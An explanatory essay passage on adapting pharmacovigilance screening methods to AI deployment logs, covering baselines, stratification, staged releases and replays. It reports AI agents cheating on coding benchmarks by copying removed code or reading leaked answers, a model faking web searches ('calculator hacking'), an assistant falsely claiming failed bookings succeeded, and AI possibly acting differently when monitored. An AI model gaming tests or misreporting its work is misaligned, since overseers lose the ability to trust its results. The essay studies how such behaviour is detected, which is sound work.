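Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at point p. The average density of the other groups serves as the expected count, but the program subtracts it instead of dividing by it. Subtracting favours common actions. Suppose one kind of action makes up 12% of a group's actions and 10% of everyone else's, while another makes up 0.1% and 0.001%. The differences are 2 percentage points and about 0.1, but the ratios are 1.2 and 100, so subtraction would rank the first action higher and division would rank the second higher. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

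The paper also describes the difference as a visual guide and not a statistical test. It has no interval or threshold, and it is unknown how many coloured areas would appear by chance. The average weights the other groups equally, regardless of size, whereas a drug-safety comparator gives more weight to drugs with more reports.

The researchers tried Hodoscope on three coding benchmarks with more than 63,000 actions. On one of them, Commit0, agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed. The map showed an unusual cluster for a model called MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been copying the original code, which it could still access. Nobody had reported this loophole before. After the organisers closed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long.

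Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks and each of these models lost two. Some of this loss could be ordinary variation between runs. If these four models also copied code, they raised the baseline for MiniMax-M2.5 and partly masked its copying, as statins did with other drugs linked to muscle breakdown.

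On the other two benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, Hodoscope found known forms of cheating. An agent can pass ImpossibleBench's tasks only by cheating. On SWE-bench, a faulty setup had left the answers accessible to a model called iQuest.

To measure the saving in effort, the researchers had the program rank the actions for review and counted how many a person would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They then removed parts of the program to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average over ten trials.

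| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with a random order, the full program reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, it did about as well without comparing groups, when it looked only for dense areas within the group under suspicion. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where results without it varied widely between trials (mean 62, standard deviation 72). These results are fairly weak evidence that such a search works because of the expected count.

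The summaries mattered more on SWE-bench. Without them, actions tend to cluster by software project instead of by purpose, so the same behaviour in two projects can appear in different parts of the map. The summaries do part of what MedDRA does in drug safety.

The factor of 6 to 23 is also a best case, because it covers only the group known to contain the cheating. With a new set of runs, a reviewer would have to look through every group without knowing when to stop. In the comparisons between models, at least, the benchmarks gave each model the same tasks. In a deployment log, one model might handle mostly legal questions and another mostly code, and the map would then show differences between the users' requests.

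Hodoscope has an advantage over asking a language model to look for misconduct. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from SWE-bench in which an agent had looked up the answer. The model judged the action routine until the researchers gave it a report describing the loophole. A classifier doesn't label behaviour that it fails to recognise as a problem, so that behaviour won't appear in a table of labels.

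Once a person has recognised a new behaviour on the map, examples of it can help to build a label. The researchers added six such examples to the instructions of language models that were checking ImpossibleBench runs for cheating. The AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o mini, a weak model, but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4 mini, a much stronger one. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4 mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples led the stronger model to focus on those forms of cheating and miss others.

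## Why does the expected count shift in AI logs?

Most of the comparisons in the last section gave every model the same tasks. In deployment, users choose their own tasks, companies replace models every few months, and analysts change the classifiers that label the records. Any of these can change a model's expected count even when that model stays the same. A behaviour can also become more common without changing O/E.

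How much a change distorts the comparison depends on where the expected count comes from. An internal baseline comes from the same log as the observed count, as in the tables in the first section. An external baseline comes from an earlier period or another source, such as a different product.

### Mixed traffic

Suppose 20% of a log's 100,000 records are agent tasks, in which the system carries out work in several steps. Behaviour A occurs in 30% of the agent tasks and behaviour B in 20%. Each occurs in 1% of the other records. A and B are independent within each group.

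| | Records | With A | With B | With both (O) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent tasks** | 20,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Other records** | 80,000 | 800 | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| **All, without groups** | 100,000 | 6,800 | 4,800 | 1,208 | 326 |

Without stratification, O/E is 3.7 and the lower limit of the IC is about 1.8, so the pair would pass even the stricter threshold of 1. Stratifying by group brings O/E back to 1, as stratifying by age did in the drug X example.

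If agent tasks grow to 40% of the log in the next period and the model doesn't change, O rises to 2,406 and the pooled E to 1,084, so O/E falls to 2.2. An analyst with an internal baseline would think the problem had eased, while one who used last period's count as the baseline would think it had doubled. Stratification gives a ratio of 1 in both periods.

If p is the share of agent tasks and N the number of records, the false excess is:

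O − E = N × p × (1 − p) × (difference in A's rate) × (difference in B's rate)

With 20% agent tasks, the excess is 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.29 × 0.19, or about 882. The excess is largest when agent tasks make up half of the log, but the observed-to-expected ratio peaks at a much lower share because the expected count, E, is small when agent tasks are rare.

| Share of agent tasks | O | Pooled E | Pooled O/E |
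|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 310 | 48 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 1,208 | 326 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 2,406 | 1,084 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 4,802 | 3,920 | 1.2 |

As a new kind of use spreads, a pair like this would seem to get worse quickly and then improve slowly. The false association is strongest when agent tasks make up about 4% of the log, which is also when an analyst is least likely to have put them in a separate group.

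### How quickly use changes

Published usage figures suggest that shifts of this size are ordinary. Writing fell from 34.1% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, and work of all kinds from 51.6% to 32.2%. An expected count still based on the 2024 share of coding requests would be about three times too high.

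Some of that coding may have moved to another log. The figures exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI thinks coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. In one week of June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. If Codex went from 10% to 30% of the turns in a combined log, the overall rate of tool use would rise from about 26% to 33%, even if the rate for each product stayed the same.

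The change can be even faster inside one organisation. Codex produced almost none of the AI output of OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff in January 2026. Its share reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. An expected count based on those departments' first-quarter logs would reflect mostly chat, but it would be compared with a May log of mostly agent work.

In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations with its model on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break during the February sample, so part of the drop in coursework was probably seasonal.

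Use also varies within a week. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a behaviour occurred in 2% of personal conversations and 0.2% of others, its overall rate would be about 0.8% on a Wednesday and 1.1% on a Sunday. With a weekday baseline, the count every Sunday would therefore be about a third higher than expected. Single dates can cause much larger shifts. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

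An external baseline becomes less accurate when the mix of requests changes, because the old count describes different requests. The change also shifts a pooled internal ratio, as the growth of agent tasks did above. Stratification protects against both problems only if the analyst knows which groups matter and each group has enough records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 activities in nearly 100 countries, which makes about 16,000 groups. Its sample of a million requests a month includes roughly 320,000 work requests, or about 20 per group. A behaviour that occurs once in 500 requests would be missing from nearly all of these groups.

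### Updates that reach everyone at once

When a new drug goes on sale, most patients keep taking older drugs, and their records provide the comparison. A company, however, can replace its AI model for every user on the same day. Every record logged after that day comes from the new version, so its row total equals the grand total. The expected count E then equals the observed count O, and O/E is exactly 1 however badly the new version behaves.

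If the analyst includes older records as a comparison, the model version and the date change together. Anything else that changed that week, such as the start of a school term, would then look like an effect of the new model.

These replacements come often. Between April and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Business users' weekly requests to these most capable models rose 3.5-fold between April and November, while their requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, so the top models' share of requests grew 2.5-fold. If that share was 10% in April, it was 25% in November, and the highest possible O/E for these models fell from 10 to 4.

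Models running side by side may still serve different products. In Anthropic's June report, Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, handled 54% of sessions in the coding tool Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in the chat and Cowork products. Suppose a log is half Claude Code and half chat, and a behaviour occurs in 2% of coding sessions and never in chat, whichever model is running. Opus would then have a proportional reporting ratio of about 2.5 without being any worse than the other models.

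Anthropic ran into this problem when it scored how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, the difference was 0.26. The model may therefore explain some of the gap, but the product seems to matter more.

Changes to the system prompt can be harder to notice. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message, and the company can change it without changing the model. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions. Later goblin counts in Codex partly reflect that instruction, so a low count would not mean that the model had lost the underlying tendency.

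OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. The people who run it could serve as a comparison group over the same period, but a poor one, because they probably want goblins and may ask for them.

### When a behaviour rises everywhere

An internal baseline can't detect a rise that affects all records in the same proportion. If a behaviour becomes k times as common under every setting, both O and the column total grow by a factor of k. E is proportional to the column total, so it grows by the same factor and O/E doesn't change.

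The table below shows how different changes would affect the calendar example from the first section, where the tool and the false claim occurred together 60 times against an expected 20. In each of the other rows, the joint count triples to 180 for a different reason. The last two columns divide by the previous period's count and by its rate among calendar records.

| What happened | Internal O/E | Count compared with last period | Rate compared with last period |
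|---|---|---|---|
| Last period | 3.0 | – | – |
| False claims triple under every setting | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| False claims triple only with the calendar | 7.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Calendar use triples, model unchanged | 2.7 | 3 | 1 |
| A new classifier flags three times as many records everywhere | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

An external baseline shows the general rise that the internal one misses. But if the baseline is a plain count from last period, that rise could just reflect more use of the calendar. Mengesha and colleagues describe the same problem with public incident counts, which mix the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use and people's willingness to report it. They recommend estimating the trend in use separately from the trend in harm. The last column does this by dividing by the number of calendar records.

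Comparing rates still assumes that the calendar requests are of the same kind as before. If people started asking for harder bookings, with several guests in different time zones, false claims per request could rise with no change in the model. Neither ratio distinguishes a new classifier from a real rise in false claims, because the first and last changes in the table give identical results.

The spread of goblin mentions during GPT-5.4's training was nearly a rise of this kind. OpenAI had gotten its first clue several months earlier, from an external baseline.

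External baselines also go out of date. Insurers face the same problem when they set prices from past losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the most advanced AI changes too fast for this pricing method to work, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a one-year-old baseline would describe agents that could only handle tasks about an eighth as long as current agents can.

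They also estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A fault at one provider could therefore affect many companies at once. A company that used other companies' logs as its external baseline might find that the counts in those logs had all risen by the same amount.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by Sam McAllister, traces the complaints to three infrastructure faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

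The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% at the worst hour, at the end of August. Suppose a certain kind of bad answer occurs in 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of misrouted ones. These rates are invented to show how differently the two baselines would perform.

| | 0.8% misrouted | 16% misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of bad answers | 2.06% | 3.28% |
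| Compared with an earlier period (external) | 1.03 | 1.64 |
| O/E for the wrong server type (internal) | 4.8 | 3.0 |

In the early weeks, the external baseline would show a rise of only 3%. With a million requests, that is too large to be chance, but an ordinary weekend could change the rate by more. The internal comparison would show a ratio of almost 5 from the start, with 800 bad answers on the wrong servers against an expected 165, but only if the software recorded the server type and someone included it among the settings.

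The harm also looks more widespread when counted by person. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning later messages from the same person tended to go to the same server. A few users therefore got many bad answers, and their records were not independent evidence.

Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services, which had much lower rates of misrouting. The rate peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and was below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Those services could have served as a comparison group for the same days, a little like a region where a suspect drug is not yet on sale. The businesses that use them may differ from Anthropic's direct customers, so the analyst would have to check that the gap between the two groups did not exist before the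 misrouting began.

McAllister explains that Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The three faults also overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. The first fault began on 5 August. More than five weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), announced that the company had identified the causes.

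Three faults with different symptoms are hard to tell apart with any baseline. A comparison with July would show them as one modest decline. An internal table could separate them only if it had a column for each symptom and a row for each server type.

### New classifiers and new units

Changing the classifier makes an external baseline less reliable almost by definition, because the old and new counts measure different things. In Akpinar and colleagues' study of chatbot replies, switching classifiers could change the expected count by a factor of 2.5. Using one classifier's history as another's baseline could therefore create a false doubling or hide a real one.

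A classifier upgrade doesn't distort an internal baseline if the new classifier labels the whole log. If the upgrade happens partway through, the periods before and after it act like groups in mixed traffic. Suppose the classifier labels each of two unrelated behaviours in 1% of records before the upgrade and 5% after it. With 50,000 records from each period, both labels appear together in 130 records, while the expected count from the pooled rates is 90. The ratio of 1.4 comes entirely from the upgrade. If a new model had launched on the same day, it would also seem to have made both behaviours five times as common.

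Keeping the classifier's instructions unchanged helps make expected counts comparable, and Rijo reports that OpenAI labeled topics with the same instructions as in a 2025 study. But the same instructions can produce different labels when used with a different model. Baselines may also differ for less visible reasons. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the share of requests for information rose less in OpenAI's October 2026 figures than in earlier data, so the expected count for such requests would depend on which release it came from.

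The amount of work in one record can also change. According to Anthropic's March report, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls to the model, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task. Suppose a booking used to fill one record and now fills five, with the failed calendar call in the second and the false claim in the fifth. The joint count for that booking falls from one to zero, although the user still misses the meeting. Neither kind of baseline can correct for this, because the observed count no longer measures the same thing.

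### Products without a history

A new product has no earlier period to use as an external baseline. An analyst could use an older product instead, but the choice of product can determine the result in advance. If the expected rate of tool use in Codex came from ChatGPT, O/E would be 60.3 / 21.9, or about 2.8, simply because Codex is a tool for getting work done.

Differences in how people work are harder to adjust for. According to Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. A rate per user message calculated from chat or Cowork would therefore be of little use for Claude Code.

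A few months of history may not help much, because early users often differ from later ones. Codex began as a tool for software developers. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using it on individual accounts has grown 137-fold since August 2025, so records from its first months mostly describe different users. Doctors also prescribe a new drug to different patients at first than they do later, though the number of patients seldom grows that quickly.

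An internal baseline is available from the first day, but with few records, shrinkage would keep most pairs below the threshold. As new kinds of users arrived, the pooled ratios would rise and fall, as they did with agent tasks.

### Users who adapt

People change how they use a system as they learn what it can do. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task users gave Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

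A change in the mix of tasks can make a better model look worse. Suppose an old model fails at 2% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and a new model halves both rates. If long tasks grow from 10% to 50% of requests because users trust the new model with more, the overall failure rate rises from 3.8% to 5.5%. Screening against an external baseline that doesn't group tasks by length would flag the improvement as a deterioration.

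The expected number of failures can fall as users gain experience. In Anthropic's March report, conversations by people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points between people doing the same kind of task and about 4 after further adjustments. Some of these people may have learned to write better requests. Others may always have been good at it, and those who had poor results may have left. Whatever the reason, a stable group of users could show fewer failures each month with no change in the model, and the arrival of many new users could reverse the trend.

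Users may stop asking for something that keeps failing. If everyone who had missed a meeting stopped using the calendar tool, the joint count would fall while the fault remained. An AI system, unlike a drug, might also behave differently when monitored, so monitored records would be a poor baseline for its behaviour elsewhere.

### What logs have that drug databases lack

Logs also have advantages over the data drug researchers use. They include uneventful records, they show the time of each event to the second, and their owners can rerun the same input.

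The denominator lets us distinguish more use from more failures per use, as the table of calendar changes showed, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI's consumer figures leave out business customers, people who opted out of training and everything in Codex. Each company could count its own records more fully for internal use, but a person who moves from one product to another would still appear as a fall in one log and a rise in the other. Even with a complete denominator, we couldn't tell what the rate would have been if the users and their questions had been the same as last month's.

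Exact times do more to solve the problem of updates. A log's owner knows the minute a new model went live, whereas drug researchers can only estimate when a patient took a tablet. The owner can compare the hours just before and after the change, when the users were probably much the same. Some behaviours vary with the time of day, and requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, but the same hours a week earlier can show how much of the change is routine. This method works best for a sudden change in a common behaviour. It would have helped less with Anthropic's routing fault, which at first affected 0.8% of requests, and it can't help with a behaviour that occurs only twice a week.

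Running the same inputs again is the best way to control for drift in users and tasks, because it holds both constant. If an engineer sends last month's prompts to both the old model and the new one, a difference in the replies can't come from a change in the prompts. Common behaviours require a modest number of prompts. But for a label that occurs in 0.2% of replies, 1,000 prompts would produce only about two cases. The engineer would need roughly 12,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

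Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that agents depend on probabilistic models, memory, and tools they select while running. A replay of the failed booking would need the calendar as it stood that day, and if the agent took a different second step, the rest of the record would no longer apply. A user's later messages also respond to the old model's output.

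Replaying old prompts doesn't cover new kinds of tasks, and a replay on healthy servers won't reproduce a fault in the servers that handled the original request. Anthropic's evaluations also used controlled inputs, and they missed the decline that users had noticed. Replays are therefore more useful for explaining a change already found in the log than for finding one.

The owner of an AI log has far better records than drug researchers do, but these mostly make drift easier to measure. Drug researchers have less drift to measure because the same tablet stays on sale for decades, while an AI system may be replaced within three months.

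## How could a log-screening system be built and tested?

The expected count in an AI log shifts easily, so an analyst has to make most of the important decisions before calculating any ratios. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure below. Some of its steps are routine in drug safety, researchers have tried others on AI transcripts, and a few are only proposals for logs.

1. Choose the unit, usually a conversation, and define each behaviour label in writing. Drug safety does this with MedDRA, and Akpinar and colleagues did it for chatbot replies.
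2. Freeze the classifier, including its underlying model, instructions and cut-off. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the same classifiers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before and after a release.
3. Limit how much each user can contribute, for example by keeping one random conversation per user per week. Regulators remove duplicate reports, but this stricter rule is a proposal.
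4. Calculate E within each combination of model version and task type, and add up the results. If the version is itself the setting, group by task type only. Stratification is standard in drug safety, and Zhao and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared agents.
5. Add half a record to O and E, and calculate the lower limit of the IC. This is standard in drug safety but apparently untried on pairs in an AI log. Williams and colleagues add half a case to their counts too, but only to avoid rates of zero.
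6. Rank the pairs by the lower limit, and move the most harmful behaviours up the list. Regulators also set priorities by severity. For AI transcripts, Zhong and colleagues tested a ranking based on a different score.
7. Repeat the screen on a later period without changing anything. Regulators rerun their screens regularly, but a formal second test is a proposal for logs.
8. Read a sample of the joint records. This is routine in drug safety, and researchers have done it with AI transcripts.

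Step 3 limits the effect of heavy users and scripts. In the earlier example, heavy users raised an unrelated pair's O/E to 7.7. Choosing one random conversation from each person would lower the ratio to about 1, but would also cut the log from 109,000 conversations to 10,000. An analyst looking for rare behaviours could instead keep every conversation and require each flag to involve at least three accounts.

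The rule for removing duplicates also needs to stay fixed. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the number of merged reports in Europe's database of suspected side effects doubled in a year, partly because the agency changed its formula for detecting duplicates.

Storing the totals in advance makes the screen much faster. On American insurance claims, the original program for temporal pattern discovery took 36 hours to analyse one drug-event pair. Lavallee and colleagues wrote a version that stored the totals, and it analysed ten pairs in 31 minutes.

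### Repairing the baseline

| What makes the baseline unfair | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a new model at once | Staged release | Slower release, two versions to run |
| Users or tasks change | Replay the same prompts on both versions | Replays may not match real use |
| The classifier changes | Relabel old records | Computing, and keeping old conversations |
| Different people choose different settings | Compare each user with themselves | New and one-time users drop out |

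In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a random share of users while the others keep the old one. Both groups go through the same holidays and news events, and the old version's rate supplies the expected count, E. Suppose a log gains 400,000 records a week, 10% of users have the new version, and a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 records under the old one. E for the new version is 4 a week. If the new version doubles the rate, the half-record rule has about a 28% chance of flagging the increase after one week and a 91% chance after four.

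Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows why a company might accept the delay. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding tool worse. One reduced how long the model thought by default, one had a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and one added an instruction to keep answers short. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the result looked like a general but uneven decline. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company now plans gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

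Replaying old prompts through a new model tests it without experimenting on users. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of each misbehaviour in these replies to predict its rate in real use. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall.

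One of the behaviours was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. This is very similar to pairing a calendar tool with a false claim. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2. With the replays as the baseline, O/E would be about 21, mostly because the replay system didn't reproduce real conditions.

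Williams and colleagues traced the error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay system would give the same rates as real use, so any difference must come from the system, not a change in users. Without that difference, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. A log's owner could run this check before using replays to calculate E.

Agents also need their tools during a replay. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results recorded in the original run, so the tools don't have to run again. It suggests comparing versions on 50 saved cases, which may reveal large changes but is far too few for rare behaviours. The recorded results also don't cover tool calls that weren't in the original run.

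Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools for internal coding tasks. The model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. When a second model had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the first model lacked those resources, the second chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

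When the classifier changes, the analyst can run the new one on old records. EMA does something similar with drug reports, and recoded 66,150 of them in 2025. An AI log may be too large to relabel completely, but the analyst can relabel all the records for the setting being studied and a random sample of the rest. In the calendar example, that could mean all 10,000 calendar records and 40,000 of the other 390,000. This would include every calendar record with the label, and about 76 of the sampled records would also have it, enough to estimate the label's general rate to within about 23%. Sampling would avoid less relabelling in a screen of many settings, because the screen needs all the records for each rare setting.

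Comparing users with themselves before and after a change helps when different kinds of people choose different settings. Suppose 1,000 people switch on a cheerful personality option. They encounter 30 false claims in the two weeks before and 60 in the two weeks after, while false claims among other users rise by half. If everyone's use stays the same, the expected count is 30 × 1.5 = 45, and O/E is 60/45, or about 1.3. Without the adjustment for the rise among other users, it would be 2.

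People may change a setting because something has just gone wrong, which makes the period just before the change unusually bad. A fairer baseline would end some weeks before the change. Comparing users with themselves would have suited the bug in Claude Code, since the same person could have sessions with and without an idle hour, but someone would still have had to think to record idle time as a setting.

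### Testing the screen with known answers

An analyst can measure how many real links the screen misses by planting artificial ones in a copy of the log, adding a behaviour label to randomly chosen records that have a given setting. This is similar to the synthetic positive controls suggested for drug data. The next table gives the chance that the half-record rule flags a planted pair of setting and behaviour, if the records are independent and E is exact.

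| Expected count | True ratio 2 | True ratio 5 | True ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 | 5% | 56% | 97% |
| 5 | 42% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

If the screen finds fewer planted pairs than this, the counting or the baseline is probably faulty. Added labels can't test the classifier, so the analyst also has to plant whole conversations, as researchers did to test the search for unusual pairs of features. Artificial conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, so this test is likely to overstate the classifier's accuracy.

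Planted conversations could also test Williams and colleagues' assumption that their automated audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their sample. They needed this assumption to conclude that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. In their sample of about 700,000 replies, a behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

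False alarms are easier to measure, because a log's owner can invent settings that have no effect, such as the last digit of an account number. With ten digits and 100 behaviour labels, there are 1,000 pairs. If each label occurs 100 times, every pair has an expected count of 10, and the half-record rule should flag about 10 of the 1,000 by chance. If the labelled records came in batches of six, each from a single user, the rule would flag about 240. The analyst would then need to fix step 3 before looking at any real setting.

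A dark screen background can't make an assistant lie about a booking, but people who choose it may write more code than others. That would make it a better negative control for confounding than an account number, which can't reveal confounding because it is unrelated to how people use the assistant. The ratios for many such harmless settings would show how much confounding remains after stratification, and the analyst could use them to calibrate the results for the settings under study, as drug researchers do.

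### How many flags can people review?

Suppose a screen produces 200 flags a month and 5% of them point to real problems. Reviewers will find ten real problems and 190 false alarms. If each flag takes half an hour to review, that is 100 hours of work a month, or ten hours for each real problem.

Checking a later period removes most false leads caused by chance. Suppose chance produced 100 of the 190 false leads, each with an expected count of 10, and confounding or classifier errors produced the rest. Only one or two of the 100 would be flagged again, but most of the other 90 would return because their causes would remain. If all ten real problems were also flagged again, the share of correct flags would rise from 5% to about 10%.

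However, real problems with few records may not be flagged in both periods. A behaviour that has doubled from an expected count of 5 has a 42% chance of being flagged in a given period but only a 17% chance of being flagged in both. Requiring only a ratio above 1 in the later period would miss fewer real problems but produce more false leads.

Europe's drug regulator, EMA, has a similar workload. In 2025, it reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, closed 894 (74.4%) and sent 33 (2.7%) to its safety committee for a full assessment. Most of the others were still under review. A case may be closed because the side effect is already known, so not every closed case is a false alarm. The 1,201 also included cases from medical journals and other regulators, so the 2.7% doesn't measure the accuracy of the statistics alone. The committee assessed 60 signals that year, including those from national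 authorities, and 26 led to changes in the information for doctors and patients.

### What other methods find

The main alternative to counting is a language model that judges one record at a time. A good judge can detect a serious fault the first time it happens, and a screen may need such judges to produce its labels anyway. But a judge can't recognise some problems from a single record. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The goblins were odd because they appeared so often, and a judge can't detect that from one answer.

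Other programs look for unusual sequences of events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang et al.) describes some that learn from earlier runs and one that detects loops by looking for repeated calls with similar content. These methods work best when a fault makes a run look unusual. If an assistant has always claimed that failed bookings succeeded, a program trained on its earlier runs may treat this as normal. A count could still show that false claims are more common with the calendar than with other tools.

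A run can also go badly for the user without causing a software error. *Agent System Operations*, by a different group, gives the example of a patient who wants to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a new one. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary log monitoring may miss this because every tool call can return a success code. A screen might flag the combination of the cancellation tool and the label "user left without an appointment", and a reviewer who read the records would see that the agent took the steps in the wrong order.

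Clustering can find behaviours that nobody has labelled, but ordinary clustering is a poor way to find faults that one group repeats. Zhong and colleagues compared their program, Hodoscope, with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, which they used to rank each action by how little it resembled other groups' actions. With HDBSCAN, a reviewer would have had to read an average of 4, 20 and 87 actions on three benchmarks to reach the first clear case of cheating, even though the researchers chose its settings using the known answers. The 87 was worse than a random order. With Hodoscope, the average was never more than four. HDBSCAN gives a high rank to any odd action, even if it happened only once, whereas Hodoscope favours actions that one group repeats.

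FAMAS is the method in the log-analysis survey that most resembles O/E. It uses repeated runs of the same task to score how suspicious each agent and action is. Programmers use similar scores to find faulty code, by counting how often each part runs in failed and successful tests. The table of counts is much like the one for drugs and events, with an action in place of the drug and a failed run in place of the event. But the method requires knowing which runs failed, and deployment logs often don't record that.

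The half-record rule can't detect a single grave event, because it never flags a pair with only one or two records. According to EMA's *Signal management*, the agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Reviewers give reports of these events special attention whatever the statistics show. The owner of an AI log could keep a similar list, with events such as the deletion of a customer's data, and investigate every case.

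Even that may be too late if the action is irreversible. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues tested agents in 96 runs, 72 of which contained a deliberate fault. Repairing the outcome after a failed run produced the right final result in 99% of runs, but only 50% avoided unsafe actions, the same share as without repairs. Interrupting the agent when something looked wrong raised that share to 87.5%. A monthly count can't replace monitoring that can interrupt an agent during a run.

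### After a flag

Reviewers can start by reading about 20 of the records that have both the setting and the label, along with some that have only the setting. They need to check whether the labels are correct, how many accounts are involved and when the excess began. For example, if they read 20 of the 60 records that involve the calendar tool and contain a false claim, and most of the claims came after the calendar returned an error, they might suspect that the assistant misinterprets the error message.

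Reading more records can't show whether a clearer message would help. Wang and colleagues make the same point about methods for finding the causes of failures. Most of these methods rely on associations in recorded runs. One exception, DoVer, changes the suspected message, instruction or plan and reruns the steps that follow. Another method replays a run exactly up to the point of the change, so differences in earlier steps can't affect the result.

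Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its coding tool by removing individual lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed that the instruction to keep answers short had lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. OpenAI traced the goblins to a training reward, then removed that reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data.

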